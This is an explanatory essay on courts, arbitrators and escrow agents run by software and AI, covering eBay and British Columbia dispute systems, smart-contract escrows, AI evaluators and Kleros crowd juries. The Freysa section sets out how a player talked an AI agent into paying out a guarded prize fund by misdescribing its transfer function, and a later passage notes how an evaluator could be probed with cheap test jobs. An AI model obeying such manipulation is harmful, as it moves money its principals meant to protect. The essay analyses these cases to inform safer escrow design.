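# Courts, arbitrators and escrow agents run by AI

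## What do courts, arbitrators and escrow agents do, and which parts has software taken over?

Courts, arbitrators and escrow agents are third parties that people use when they don't want to rely on each other's word. A court is part of the state. It can summon a defendant who never agreed to appear, and its judgments bind both sides by law. Arbitration is private. Two parties agree, often in a contract signed long before any dispute, that someone they choose will decide it. The arbitrator's binding decision is called an award, and courts will normally enforce it without rehearing the case. The loser can ask a court to cancel the award, which is called annulment, setting aside or vacatur. The grounds are narrow, typically that there was no valid agreement to arbitrate, that the arbitrator was corrupt or partial, or that one side had no fair chance to present its case. In most countries, a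 mistake about the law does not by itself make an award invalid.

An escrow agent is a third party who holds money or property until agreed conditions are met. When a house is sold, for example, the buyer may pay the price to a lawyer, who passes it on once the seller has handed over the deed. The agent may have very little to decide unless the buyer and seller disagree about whether a condition has been met. The agent must then either wait for a court or judge the matter alone.

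Courts, arbitrators and escrow agents are all enforcers, meaning that they decide disputes or carry out the decisions. Two kinds of software can now do parts of their work. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain in common. It holds and moves digital assets by its own rules, so it can serve as an escrow agent without a person. A language model is an AI system trained on text. It can read a case file and write a reasoned decision, which is most of what a judge or arbitrator visibly does. An enforcer is an AI enforcer when an AI system makes its decisions, even if a person signs the rulings without having done any of the thinking.

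### The four jobs of an enforcer

Suppose a buyer pays for a new laptop and says that an old, broken one arrived. Somebody has to find out what the seller shipped and what state it arrived in. Somebody has to apply the rule, which may promise a refund for goods that differ from their description, and somebody has to return the money. If the seller protests that the buyer swapped the laptops, somebody has to hear that challenge.

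Traditional enforcers divide these jobs. A trial judge finds the facts and applies the rule, a bailiff or sheriff collects the money, and a higher court hears the appeal. An arbitrator does the judge's job but cannot take money from anyone's bank account, so a winner whose opponent refuses to pay must go to court. A smart contract moves money reliably but cannot tell a new laptop from an old one unless someone gives it that information.

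Dividing the work is slow and expensive, but it also means that several people have to act on a bad decision before it harms anyone, and some of them can refuse. Automation that combines the jobs removes both the expense and the chance of refusal.

### Four degrees of automation

A convenient way to sort automated enforcers is by where the last human stands.

1. AI assists, and a person decides. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small claims and some other civil disputes, software guides people through the first steps and a human member makes any binding ruling.
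2. AI drafts, and a human signs. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which prepares an award for a human arbitrator to review, works this way.
3. AI decides, and a human hears appeals. eBay built such a process for auction bids that the winner never paid.
4. AI decides and executes, with no appeal. An example would be an escrow contract on a blockchain that pays out on a language model's verdict, where nobody holds a key that could stop or reverse the payment.

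The Canadian tribunal and eBay didn't need a language model for this; they used software that followed fixed rules. The human's role would have been the same with more capable software. An enforcer can also automate some jobs more than others, as eBay's did.

Outsiders have the most trouble telling whether software only drafted a ruling or also decided it. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports an allegation that an American judge left a whole ruling to AI. A federal court upheld the judge's immunity from suit. If the allegation is true, the judge only signed the ruling, and the parties could not have learned that by reading it.

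### Online dispute resolution before language models

Online dispute resolution means settling disputes through a website or app, with or without human deciders. Its best-known early success began in 1999, when Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, offered through a link on an obscure eBay help page to help buyers and sellers with their disputes. Many cases came in, and the pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade, whose mediators settled several million disputes over the ratings that eBay users give each other. In 2003 eBay took the work in-house and hired Colin Rule to run it.

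*Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) reports that only about 1% of purchases on eBay went wrong, but that this meant more than 60 million disputes a year, with an average of about $100 at stake. A staff of 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up, so eBay handled disputes in stages. Software first asked the buyer what was wrong and suggested likely solutions. Buyer and seller then negotiated through eBay's forms and messages. If that failed, the case was decided by eBay or by PayPal, the payment company eBay had bought in 2002.

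People on eBay's customer support team made that last decision, according to *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014). A buyer could escalate a claim to the team after three business days without a settlement, and the team answered on the refund within 48 hours. A buyer could win at most the purchase price plus the original shipping. If a defective phone battery set fire to the buyer's home, eBay would return the price of the phone, and the buyer would have to sue for the damage to the house.

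eBay automated disputes over unpaid bids more fully. A seller reported that the winning bidder had not paid, and the bidder had seven days to respond. The seller could end the discussion at any point and give the bidder a "strike". Software counted the strikes and suspended accounts that collected too many in too short a time. Bidders could appeal, and the software granted every first appeal without telling them that approval was automatic. Since 98% of appeals concerned a first strike, staff had to read very few. Rule puts the number at a few thousand a year, while Del Duca and colleagues, including Rule, wrote of tens of thousands of human interventions in tens of millions of disputes. By either figure, a person looked at well under 1% of cases.

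The software issued a strike on the seller's word, without investigating whether the bidder had paid or had a good excuse. The automatic first appeal made up for the errors this was bound to produce. The scheme was tolerable because a single mistaken strike did the bidder almost no harm. A process that took a thousand dollars on one party's word would need a stronger justification.

The same caution applies to the slides *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), which report that software alone resolved 90% of eBay's disputes. The slides also state that most cases ended amicably, so a large part of the 90% must have been settled by buyers and sellers agreeing through eBay's forms, without a verdict from anyone. The figure is good evidence that software can handle a negotiation, but much weaker evidence that it can judge a dispute.

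Within the system, only eBay's and PayPal's own staff could overrule an outcome. Rule arrived believing that eBay, as neither buyer nor seller, would make a credible neutral. He found that users rarely saw it as one. eBay set their fees, ranked their listings and could suspend their accounts, and sellers, who came back again and again, had a built-in advantage over buyers. (A party that appears before the same enforcer many times is called a repeat player.)

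Rule later took online dispute resolution to state and local courts, as he recounts in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*. By then, British Columbia had built a public tribunal around the idea. The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 and now hears small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, condominium disputes of any size, some road accident claims and a few other matters. Everyone starts with the Solution Explorer, an online questionnaire that provides legal information and template letters based on the user's answers. The parties can then negotiate online, and a human case manager tries to help them agree. If they cannot, a tribunal member decides.

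The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows roughly how many disputes end at each stage. People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025 and filed 8,806 claims. The tribunal takes the gap as a sign that many people solved their problem alone. Some surely did, but others may have given up, and the figures don't distinguish between the two groups. Of the disputes the tribunal closed, 54% ended in agreement or withdrawal, 16% in a ruling against someone who had failed to respond or broken the rules, and 23% in a full decision by a member.

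Taking in claims through software did not shorten waits at the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The average dispute took 277 days, up from 150 two years earlier, because claims multiplied while the budget for staff and members did not keep pace. The tribunal's later monthly statistics show 6,648 small claims open at the start of a month, against 4,589 at the end of March 2025. Anyone who runs such a tribunal will be tempted to let software write the decisions too. For now a person decides each dispute. A party can ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the decision, as 33 did that year, and a judge there can overrule it. The tribunal's orders have the force of court orders, but it does not collect the money, so a winner whose opponent will not pay must turn to the courts.

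The European Union's platform, which opened in February 2016, automated less than either. EU Monitor describes a website that translated messages, identified an approved dispute body that could handle the case, and tracked deadlines. The dispute bodies did the rest of the work, but only if the trader agreed. If the parties had not settled on a body within 30 days, the software closed the complaint.

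In 2020 the European ODR platform drew 3.3 million visitors and 17,461 complaints, according to the European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021). The 30-day timer closed 89% of those complaints, traders refused another 6%, consumers withdrew 4%, and 1% reached a dispute body. Outcomes were somewhat better than these figures suggest, since a fifth of the consumers who answered a survey said their dispute had been resolved, on the platform or off it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024) shut the platform on 20 July 2025, noting that about 200 cases a year from the whole Union were reaching a dispute body.

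The European site had enough software but no power over traders, who could end a complaint by ignoring it. eBay had that power because payments ran through PayPal and sellers needed their accounts. British Columbia has it too, because a defendant who doesn't respond can lose the case. Automated dispute resolution has worked where somebody already had power over the parties, so the parties need some reason to trust whoever holds that power.

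### Why people trust an enforcer

People seldom trust an enforcer because they have examined its judgment. Mostly they rely on four things around it.

One is consent. The parties to an arbitration agreed to it, at least on paper. Consent is weaker on a marketplace, where people must accept the marketplace's own judge in order to trade. A court doesn't need consent and relies more heavily on the others.

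Courts and tribunals also give reasons for their decisions, which help appeal judges find and correct mistakes. In 2024 British Columbia's Court of Appeal overturned a tribunal's ruling that an inflatable hot tub on a balcony was "patio furniture". The tribunal's written reasons gave weight to how easily the tub could be moved, which the judges thought had led it away from the plain meaning of the condominium's bylaw.

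A tribunal's reasons are useful because a reviewing court can check them. Also in 2024, the province's Supreme Court set aside a decision about alterations to a condominium unit, partly because the tribunal's reasons did not show that it had adequately considered whether the central factual dispute needed a fuller procedure, such as an oral hearing. From September 2028, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) will require consumer dispute bodies that use automated means in their decisions to tell the parties in advance and let them ask for review by a natural person.

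The last power is the power to replace the enforcer. British Columbia appoints tribunal members for renewable terms of up to five years, and companies that dislike an arbitrator can name another next time. This power protects people only if both sides share it. Rule recalls that in the international scheme for disputes over internet domain names, the complainant alone picked the firm that would decide, and cases went to whichever firm looked friendliest to complainants. For that reason, when eBay set up outside review of ratings in car sales, it assigned the cases to three firms in rotation.

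Consent, stated reasons, review and the power to replace an enforcer all developed around human deciders, and each can continue as a formality after an AI system takes over. A party can consent to a model it knows nothing about. A model will give reasons for any result, whether or not those reasons produced it. A reviewer can approve decisions he cannot check, and nobody replaces an enforcer whose faults have gone unnoticed. It is therefore an open question which of the four still protect anyone once the enforcer is an AI.

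## How does an automated escrow decide when to release the money?

Suppose a buyer hires a freelancer to draw a set of illustrations for $1,000. Whoever goes first risks getting nothing in return, so they put the $1,000 in escrow with a smart contract. The contract can check who signed a message, what time it is and how much money has arrived, but it can't judge the quality of the drawings. An automated escrow therefore has to replace "the work is good" with a condition that the contract can check.

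Occasionally a program can check the goods themselves. *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies*, by Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, cites a 2016 sale in which a buyer paid bitcoins for the solution to a Sudoku. A program cannot check most goods this way. Goharshady (2021) argues in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* that strangers cannot trade physical goods securely over a blockchain without a trusted third party, and that the usual attempt to do without one lets the seller extort the buyer. Illustrations raise the same difficulty, since somebody has to judge them.

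### Two signatures out of three

In the crudest arrangement, the buyer sends the $1,000 to a mediator, who is supposed to pass it on to the seller or send it back, but nothing stops the mediator from keeping it. The illicit marketplace Silk Road used a version of this.

A two-of-three signature escrow does stop it. The buyer sends the money to a blockchain address with three private keys, which are secret numbers that authorize payments. The buyer, the freelancer and the mediator hold one each, and it takes any two of them to move the money. If the buyer likes the drawings, the buyer and the freelancer sign without the mediator. If the buyer vanishes or refuses to pay, the freelancer takes the evidence to the mediator and those two sign. If the drawings never arrive, the mediator and the buyer sign a refund.

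Goldfeder and colleagues call an escrow secure if a malicious mediator cannot send the money to an arbitrary address without help from the buyer or the seller. The two-of-three escrow meets this definition, but a freelancer could still bribe the mediator and collect $1,000 for a blank page. No other design could prevent this, because a mediator must be able to pay one side over the other's objection, and a bribed mediator can abuse that power.

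The mediator can also refuse to sign, perhaps in the hope of a bribe. The money then stays where it is for as long as the parties disagree. One remedy is to make the mediator lock up some money too. Another is to use several mediators, with each side picking the same number, the two sides picking one more together, and a majority deciding. Working services make different compromises. According to the bitcoin company Unchained, the trading service HodlHodl holds the third key itself. Bisq, a rival, gives keys only to the two traders and relies on a time lock, which can release the money to an arbitrator if the traders cannot settle.

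### A deadline and a challenge period

A deadline lets the contract act when people don't. The ERC-792 documentation's *Implementing an Arbitrable*, a programming tutorial, builds an escrow of this kind for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Applied to the illustrations, it would work like this:

1. The buyer deposits the $1,000 and names the freelancer, an arbitrator and the text of the agreement.
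2. A challenge period begins. Until it ends, only the buyer can release the money to the freelancer.
3. If the buyer raises no objection in that time, anyone can trigger payment to the freelancer.
4. A buyer who objects must deposit the arbitrator's fee. The freelancer then has a second period in which to deposit the same fee. If the freelancer does not, the buyer can take back the $1,000 and the deposit.
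5. If both have paid, the arbitrator decides. The winner receives the $1,000 and the winner's own deposit, so the loser pays for the arbitration.

A buyer who vanishes therefore pays, whatever the freelancer delivered. That is a good result for an honest freelancer whose client has stopped answering emails, and an equally good one for a dishonest freelancer whose client is in hospital. The clock also starts when the buyer deposits the money, not when the drawings arrive, so the period has to cover both the work and the inspection. (The tutorial sets it to three minutes, for testing.)

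The arbitrator reviews a case only when both sides put up a fee. This keeps the system cheap, but a freelancer who is in the right and can't afford the fee can lose without anyone looking at the drawings.

### An outside arbitrator

The tutorial's escrow gets its rulings through ERC-792, a proposed common format for smart contracts that need an arbitrator. Kleros' *ERC-792* describes two contracts, one that gives the ruling and one that holds the money and enforces the ruling. The ruling is a number. In the tutorial, 1 means the buyer wins, 2 means the freelancer wins, and 0 means the arbitrator refused to decide.

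The escrow contract accepts that number only from the address the buyer named at the start. One person, a crowd of paid jurors or an AI model may control the address, and the contract cannot detect which. Because the arbitrator is separate from the contract, developers can easily switch arbitration services for future jobs, which preserves some of the power to replace an enforcer. But once the $1,000 is in the tutorial's contract, nobody can change the arbitrator.

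A party can appeal a wrong ruling if the arbitrator allows appeals. ERC-792 includes functions for the price of an appeal and the period for bringing it. The party must appeal before the arbitrator's contract delivers the ruling to the escrow, because delivery releases the money. A bribed arbitrator can send the $1,000 to the wrong party, but not to anyone outside the dispute.

The number 0 means that the arbitrator refuses to decide. The tutorial's code then closes the case and pays nobody, and because no other function works on a closed case, the $1,000 would stay in the contract permanently, along with one of the deposits. The documentation warns against using the code for real money, and a careful developer would add a line that splits or refunds the sum. Still, an omission like this can cost the parties more than a bad verdict, because a bad verdict pays one of them.

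### An AI model as the evaluator

Circle issues USDC, a digital token that it redeems for one US dollar. In January 2025 it published a sample escrow run by an AI model, described in *How to Build a Payments App with Instant, Low-Cost Payouts using AI* (2025). The buyer uploads the written agreement, and a model extracts the price and the list of tasks. The buyer deposits the money and the freelancer uploads the work. The model compares the work with the agreement, and if it finds the conditions met, software uses the AI agent's wallet to release the payment.

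Only that wallet can release or return the money. The buyer and the freelancer can't do so even if they agree. The escrow still works if the buyer disappears, but the published functions include no way to contest a verdict and no deadline, so if the operator shut the service down halfway through, the $1,000 would be stuck.

The contract checks only that the instruction came from the right wallet, not that a model looked at the drawings. The sample application operates that wallet with the developer's credentials, so the developer, or anyone who stole those credentials, could pay the freelancer without any verdict.

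Corey Cooper, Circle's head of developer relations, presented the system at a conference for engineers. His demonstration used a $10 job on a test network. In *Automating Escrow with USDC and AI*, Cooper (2025) said that Circle had not released such a system in production, but that two other companies, which he named, had. He thought that, for now, a model should prepare payments and a person should approve them. The documentation for Circle's blockchain, Arc, outlines a later version and lists no person to approve payments. In that version, a vision model checks the submission, and the contract pays or refunds based on the result.

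*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for jobs like this, intended for AI agents that hire one another. The buyer creates the job, names an evaluator, sets an expiry time and deposits the agreed $1,000. The freelancer submits a reference to the finished drawings, such as a digital fingerprint of the files. After that, only the evaluator can approve the work, which pays the freelancer, or reject it, which refunds the buyer. The evaluator can be an ordinary address or another smart contract, and an AI model can make the decisions for either.

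If the evaluator does not decide before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer, even if the freelancer has delivered the work. In a demonstration by Arc (2026), a $5 job expires after one hour. An evaluator outage of that length would leave the freelancer unpaid for finished work.

The draft also lets the buyer serve as evaluator, so a buyer can take the drawings, reject them and collect the refund. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject as it likes, and that the protocol has no dispute resolution. They recommend reputation records or deposits for valuable jobs.

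The proposed standard's reference code contains further risks. If the operator sets an evaluator's fee, the evaluator earns it only by approving the work, which creates an incentive to approve bad work. An administrator can change the fees while a job is under way, up to 100% of the payment, and can replace the contract's code. The standard does not require these powers, but a developer who copies the reference code will include them. The administrator, who may be unknown to both parties, can then also move the $1,000.

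In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer reported testing the evaluator's role with three models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two accepted the work and one found the evidence insufficient. The score of 0.667 fell below the developer's threshold, so the evaluator rejected the job. A threshold that high protects the buyer's money, but it also means that one model's mistake can leave an honest freelancer unpaid, with no appeal.

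Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion asked why the buyer cannot release the money when nobody disputes the work. The two-of-three escrow allows this, but under the draft even a satisfied buyer must wait for the evaluator, unless the buyer is also the evaluator.

These systems are at an early stage. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reported in March that Circle and the payments company Stripe were building for a market that had yet to appear. The choices in these templates still matter because later developers will copy them. The easiest choice to overlook is what happens to the money when someone stops responding.

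| Design | Buyer vanishes after delivery | Decider vanishes during a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Two-of-three signatures | Mediator and freelancer can release the money | Money stays locked until the parties agree |
| ERC-792 tutorial escrow | Freelancer can collect after the deadline | Money stays locked |
| Circle's 2025 sample | AI agent can still pay the freelancer | Money stays locked |
| ERC-8183, separate evaluator | Evaluator can still pay the freelancer | Buyer can get a refund at expiry |

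### The Freysa contest

Bitcoinist reports that an AI agent called Freysa went live on 22 November 2024 with control of a prize fund and a single rule, never to transfer the money. Its developers challenged the public to take it. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, with 70% of each fee going into the prize and 30% to the developers. The price of a message started at about $10 and rose as the fund grew.

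A player known as p0pular.eth won. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) counts 482 attempts by 195 players. The exact prize was $47,316.05, and a message cost $449.22 by the end, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. (The figure of $50,000 that circulated on social media rounds this up.)

Freysa had a function called "approveTransfer" for paying out the prize. Without arguing that Freysa should break its rule, the winner persuaded it that the function also authorized incoming money, and then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function to accept the donation, which paid out the whole fund.

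The rule existed only as an instruction to the model. Nothing in the payment system enforced it, so a false belief about what one function did was enough to empty the account. The 481 failures did not reduce the loss, because the payment that followed the one success could not be reversed.

A well-written escrow contract lets the model choose only between the buyer and the freelancer, so a stranger gains nothing by persuading it. But the freelancer can gain, and supplies the files that the model reads. Under ERC-8183, a freelancer can submit only once per job, which rules out 482 attempts at the same $1,000. Someone could still practice on a particular evaluator, because the draft does not require the evaluator's consent. For little more than the cost of fees, they could create small jobs, play both buyer and freelancer, and learn what that evaluator accepts.

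Models have become far more capable since 2024, so a contest with a single agent from that year is weak evidence of how often the same trick would work on a current model. The lesson about design depends less on the model's ability, because a limit that the contract enforces holds however badly the model misunderstands its task.

### Why execution matters as much as judgment

An automated escrow has held the money since before the dispute began, and it pays as soon as the ruling is final unless somebody builds in a delay. A defendant who loses in court usually has some time before the money is gone. The defendant can appeal, ask the court to suspend the order, or refuse to pay and make the winner seek enforcement. Refusal is often wrongful, but the delay gives other people a chance to notice a bad order before it does much harm.

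A card company can reverse a charge, but a blockchain transfer normally can't be reversed. Circle warns its business customers that "crypto refunds are irreversible." Cooper considers this an advantage for AI agents, because they move money so quickly that chargebacks could be catastrophic for the party expecting payment. It is a disadvantage for a party who loses money because of a mistaken verdict.

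Circle can still block an address from moving USDC, which Cooper describes as protection against sanctioned or malicious users. Blocking stops the recipient from spending the tokens but does not by itself return them, and it depends on Circle, which was not a party to the job. A buyer who knows the freelancer's identity can also sue. But Goldfeder and colleagues note that people who pay in bitcoin often deal anonymously, in which case even proof of fraud will generally not recover the money.

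Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025), a contract that the later version of the AI escrow uses, restores some of the lost time. The $1,000 stays in the contract for a fixed lockup period. During that time, the freelancer can refund it, or an arbiter can send it back to an address that the buyer chose when paying. If neither does, the freelancer can withdraw the money without anyone's permission once the period ends. The arbiter can't take the money or hold it indefinitely. However, a dishonest arbiter could still order the drawings under another name, keep them and approve their own refund.

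The contract also lets the arbiter release part of the money early, for a fee the freelancer has agreed to by signature, and hold back the rest for disputes. In Circle's example the arbiter holds back 5%, so on this job the freelancer would get $950 almost at once, less the fee, and $50 would remain. If the buyer later deserves a full refund and the freelancer's balance cannot cover it, the arbiter can advance the money and record a debt against the freelancer's future payments. The debt is worth little if the freelancer never uses the contract again. A simpler form of partial release is to split the job. With four payments of $250, any one bad verdict can cost at most $250, but somebody has to judge the work four times.

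All of these measures slow down payment, and speed was the main attraction. Circle promoted its AI escrow with a survey in which 48% of freelancers said their pay took too long to arrive, and most wanted it within 24 hours. A two-week lockup gives the buyer time to discover that the drawings are plagiarized, but it also makes every honest freelancer wait. It adds network fees too, because the freelancer needs a separate transaction to withdraw the money. Those fees rise with the number of payments, so withdrawing the same sum costs roughly ten times as much if it came from 100 jobs instead of 10.

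The delay is worthwhile only if someone can review an objection before the period ends. If the objection goes back to the model that approved the work, that model may well repeat its mistake, so the buyer needs a second reviewer that doesn't share the model's faults.

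## How does a crowd court such as Kleros reach a ruling?

A crowd court could supply that second review. It pays human strangers, usually holders of a particular digital token, to vote on the outcome of a dispute. The best known is Kleros, which began on Ethereum. Its designers try to arrange the payments so that an honest vote is also the most profitable one, rather than assuming that jurors are honest (Lesaege, George and Ast, *Kleros*, 2021).

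### One case, from deposit to payment

Suppose the buyer who put $1,000 in escrow for a set of illustrations used a contract that names Kleros as its arbitrator. The contract also specifies the number of jurors and one of Kleros's courts, which form a tree with a General Court at the root and specialized courts as branches. It lists the possible rulings, such as refunding the buyer, paying the freelancer or giving the freelancer another week. Jurors can always refuse to arbitrate, and under court policy they should do so if the decision would serve an illegal activity.

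The freelancer delivers the drawings, the buyer says they are traced, and the freelancer denies it. Once the jurors' fees are paid, both sides submit evidence and Kleros draws a panel of jurors.

Anyone can volunteer as a juror in a Kleros court by staking PNK, the Kleros token, as a deposit that the juror can lose. The chance of getting a seat is proportional to the stake. In an example from the Kleros paper, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them, and the system picks five tokens at random. One person owns two of the five and gets two votes. A limit of one vote per account would be worse, because an attacker could spread tokens over hundreds of accounts. The draw also has to be hard to manipulate, or someone could stage a dispute against himself, seat his own accounts beside one innocent juror, outvote her and collect her stake.

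Votes stay secret until voting closes. Each juror submits a digital fingerprint of her vote combined with a random number that only she knows. Nobody can read the vote from the fingerprint, and she cannot change it later. When voting closes, she publishes the vote and the number, and the contract checks them against the fingerprint. A juror who never reveals her vote loses at least as much as one who backed the losing side.

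The option with the most votes wins, even if it gets less than half of them. This causes no problem when there are two options, but if jurors could give the freelancer seven, eight or nine more days, those who wanted to allow more time could split their votes three ways and lose to an option that most jurors thought was wrong.

Then comes the payment. The most a juror can lose on a case is

D = α × minimum stake × weight,

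where α is a percentage that varies by court and the weight is the number of seats she drew. A juror who did not vote for the final outcome loses D. Each juror who did vote for it receives

(fees + lost deposits) ÷ (number of jurors who voted for the final outcome).

Kleros does this sum separately for each round of voting, but the outcome that counts is always the one from the last appeal. Suppose three jurors have one seat each, the fee is $10 per juror and D is $20. (The real fees are in ether and the stakes in PNK.)

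| First-round vote | Final ruling | Each juror who backed it | Each juror who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for freelancer | Freelancer | +$10 | none |
| 2 for freelancer, 1 for buyer | Freelancer | +$25 | −$20 |
| 2 for freelancer, 1 for buyer | Buyer, on appeal | +$70 | −$20 |
| 3 for freelancer | Buyer, on appeal | none | −$20 |

A lone dissenter whose side wins on appeal collects $70. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It gives a juror a reason to hold out against other jurors she believes are mistaken or corrupt.

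The payments also have to make it worthwhile to read the file. Lesaege and colleagues give a formula for this, which I applied to the same numbers. If careful jurors vote with the final ruling 90% of the time, a careful juror earns just under $10 a case, less the value of her time, while one who flips a coin loses about $3.35. But if the court sides with freelancers in 70% of cases, a juror can make about $3.30 a case by always voting for the freelancer without opening the file. Raising the deposit to $50 turns that gain into a loss of about $3.40. It also makes an unclear case riskier for an honest juror, and Kleros says its researchers spent part of 2025 on ways to lower the risk in hard cases.

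A party who thinks the ruling is wrong can appeal to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one. A panel of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then 31. If each juror is paid $10, those appeals cost $70, $150 and $310. Few people would appeal much further in a dispute over $1,000. Under some contracts both sides must fund the appeal, and a side that doesn't pay loses by default, even if it won the previous round. Kleros lets outsiders fund a side's appeal in return for a chance at the other side's deposit. This helps a poor party with an obviously good case, but it is less useful in a close case because investors have little reason to back either side.

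When the panels become too large for a specialized court, the case moves to the court above it, which has more jurors but less expertise. Under the General Court's policy, jurors who lack the necessary skills should uphold the lower court's ruling unless they see evidence of an attack. Once the appeals end, the ruling goes to the escrow contract, which pays out accordingly.

### Why the majority is supposed to be right

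The design depends on focal points, also called Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is the answer people expect each other to choose when they cannot communicate. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. According to Lesaege and colleagues, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. That spot's only advantage is that everyone expects everyone else to think of it.

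The hope is that truth will serve as a focal point in the same way. A juror who wants to match the others, and knows only the evidence and the court's policies, should vote for what the evidence shows, because the others are probably doing the same. This is plausible when the question is whether it rained in Paris this morning, but less so when it is whether some drawings are good enough. Lesaege and colleagues accept that a subjective case may have no obvious focal point, but argue that some answers will still look more likely than others.

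In *Kleros*, a critique for the Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal, Tan objects that the most likely answer may be the simplest one rather than the just one. Tan compares this to the school rumour that anyone stuck on a multiple-choice question should pick C. If enough jurors heard such a rule, they would earn money by following it, and the payments would confirm that it works.

In *Kleros*, Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, replies that critics have no evidence of unjust results, even though the system had by then resolved 1,365 disputes with 779 jurors. But *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) pointed out that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so it remained a conjecture that its focal point was the truth. The number of resolved disputes doesn't show how many rulings were correct. A high rate of agreement among jurors doesn't show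 this either, because the system pays jurors to agree. Measuring accuracy would require comparing rulings with answers established in some other way. Tan proposed an experiment of this kind, and Sharma endorsed it.

### What it takes to capture a panel

Suppose an attacker holds a share q of the stake in a court and Kleros draws each seat independently. With three seats, the chance that the attacker gets at least two is 3q²(1 − q) + q³. For a 30% share this is 0.189 + 0.027, or about 22%. The same calculation for larger panels gives these chances of a majority:

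| Jurors | Attacker with 30% of the stake | Attacker with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 7 | 13% | 71% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |
| 31 | 1% | 87% |

Appeals are thus a good defence against someone with a minority of the stake and a gift to someone with a majority.

Even the 30% column understates the attacker's chances, because it assumes that all the other jurors vote correctly. If each of them has a 20% chance of getting a hard case wrong, the attacker's side wins a three-juror vote 41% of the time, compared with about 10% for the wrong side when there is no attacker. The percentages are also shares of the stake in a single court, so 30% may not cost much in a small specialized court. An appeal can protect the victim only if the victim or an investor pays for it.

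In 2022 a claim for a payout from a blockchain insurance scheme, Kleros case 1170, grew from a dispute about wording into a scandal. A participant alleged that one developer with a 25% stake was corrupting the process. P2P Foundation's *Kleros* reproduces a comment by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who took no side on the accusation but thought that no individual should hold 25% of a high-level court. By the arithmetic above, such a person would control a three-seat panel 16% of the time and a seven-seat panel 7% of the time. They could also influence other jurors. Jurors earn money by guessing how the case will end, so a juror who knows what a very large holder wants has a reason to vote that way.

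Lesaege and colleagues argue that an attacker might struggle to buy half the tokens, because that many may not be for sale and the price would climb as the attacker bought. If the attacker succeeded, the rest of the community could create what blockchain developers call a fork, a copy of the system that ignores the attacker's tokens. The attacker would be left with tokens that few people wanted. In 2021 a formal procedure for this was still only a proposal. Lesaege and colleagues also say that a fork would not save the case under attack, so the buyer would still lose the $1,000.

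### The bribe that pays only if it fails

Andrew Miller, a computer scientist, thought of a bribe that need not cost money, and Buterin (2015) worked out the consequences in *The P + epsilon Attack*. P is the reward a voter gets for siding with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose the freelancer deserves to win and the buyer is a crook. The buyer publicly locks up some money and makes a promise to the three jurors. Anyone who votes for the buyer will receive $31 if the buyer loses. If the buyer wins, nobody gets anything. Leaving appeals aside, each juror faces these payoffs:

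| The other two jurors | Vote for freelancer | Vote for buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote for freelancer | +$10 | −$20 + $31 = +$11 |
| Split | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both vote for buyer | −$20 | +$10 |

A juror never does worse, and usually does better, by voting for the buyer, whatever they expect the others to do. If all three jurors reason this way, the buyer wins unanimously and pays no bribes. The attack would succeed even if all the jurors initially expected it to fail.

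Kleros has two theoretical answers to the bribe and one from experience. Lesaege and colleagues first cite a mixed strategy, in which jurors take the bribe only with a certain probability, so that the correct ruling still wins and some of them collect the attacker's money. This reply is weak because, as Buterin explained in 2015, if voting for the buyer pays a juror better than voting for the freelancer, then doing so every time pays better than doing so some of the time.

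The appeal system is a much better protection against bribery. Suppose two jurors have taken the bribe and the third expects an appeal to overturn their ruling. If she votes for the freelancer, she can expect to collect $70 as the only juror who did. A $31 bribe would leave her with only $11 after she lost her $20 deposit. To win her vote, the buyer must offer more than $90 and be able to pay that to all three jurors, or more than $270 in total. On the same figures, bribing a panel of seven takes more than $210 per juror, or $1,470 in total, and bribing a panel of 15 takes more than $6,750. The total grows with the square of the number of jurors.

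However, the attacker only has to lock up the $6,750, and gets it back if the attack works. Locking up that much to steal $1,000 is a poor plan, but the same court might hear a claim for a million dollars. The deposit D depends on the court, not on the size of the claim, so a large claim gets no extra protection unless the parties choose a court with a higher deposit or start with a bigger panel.

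The Kleros team tried such an attack on its own pilot, Doges on Trial, and Lesaege and colleagues say that focal-point voting has largely worked as expected in experiments of this kind. This is some evidence that the system works, but jurors in a pilot may be enthusiasts who want it to succeed, and jurors in a large commercial dispute would face greater temptation. Buterin thought that such schemes, even if unsound in theory, might work in practice because voters are somewhat altruistic.

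### UMA and the president's suit

UMA, another Ethereum protocol, applies the same idea on a far larger scale and without a jury. It settles disputed bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade shares in the outcomes of real events. Each share pays one dollar if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so someone has to establish what happened.

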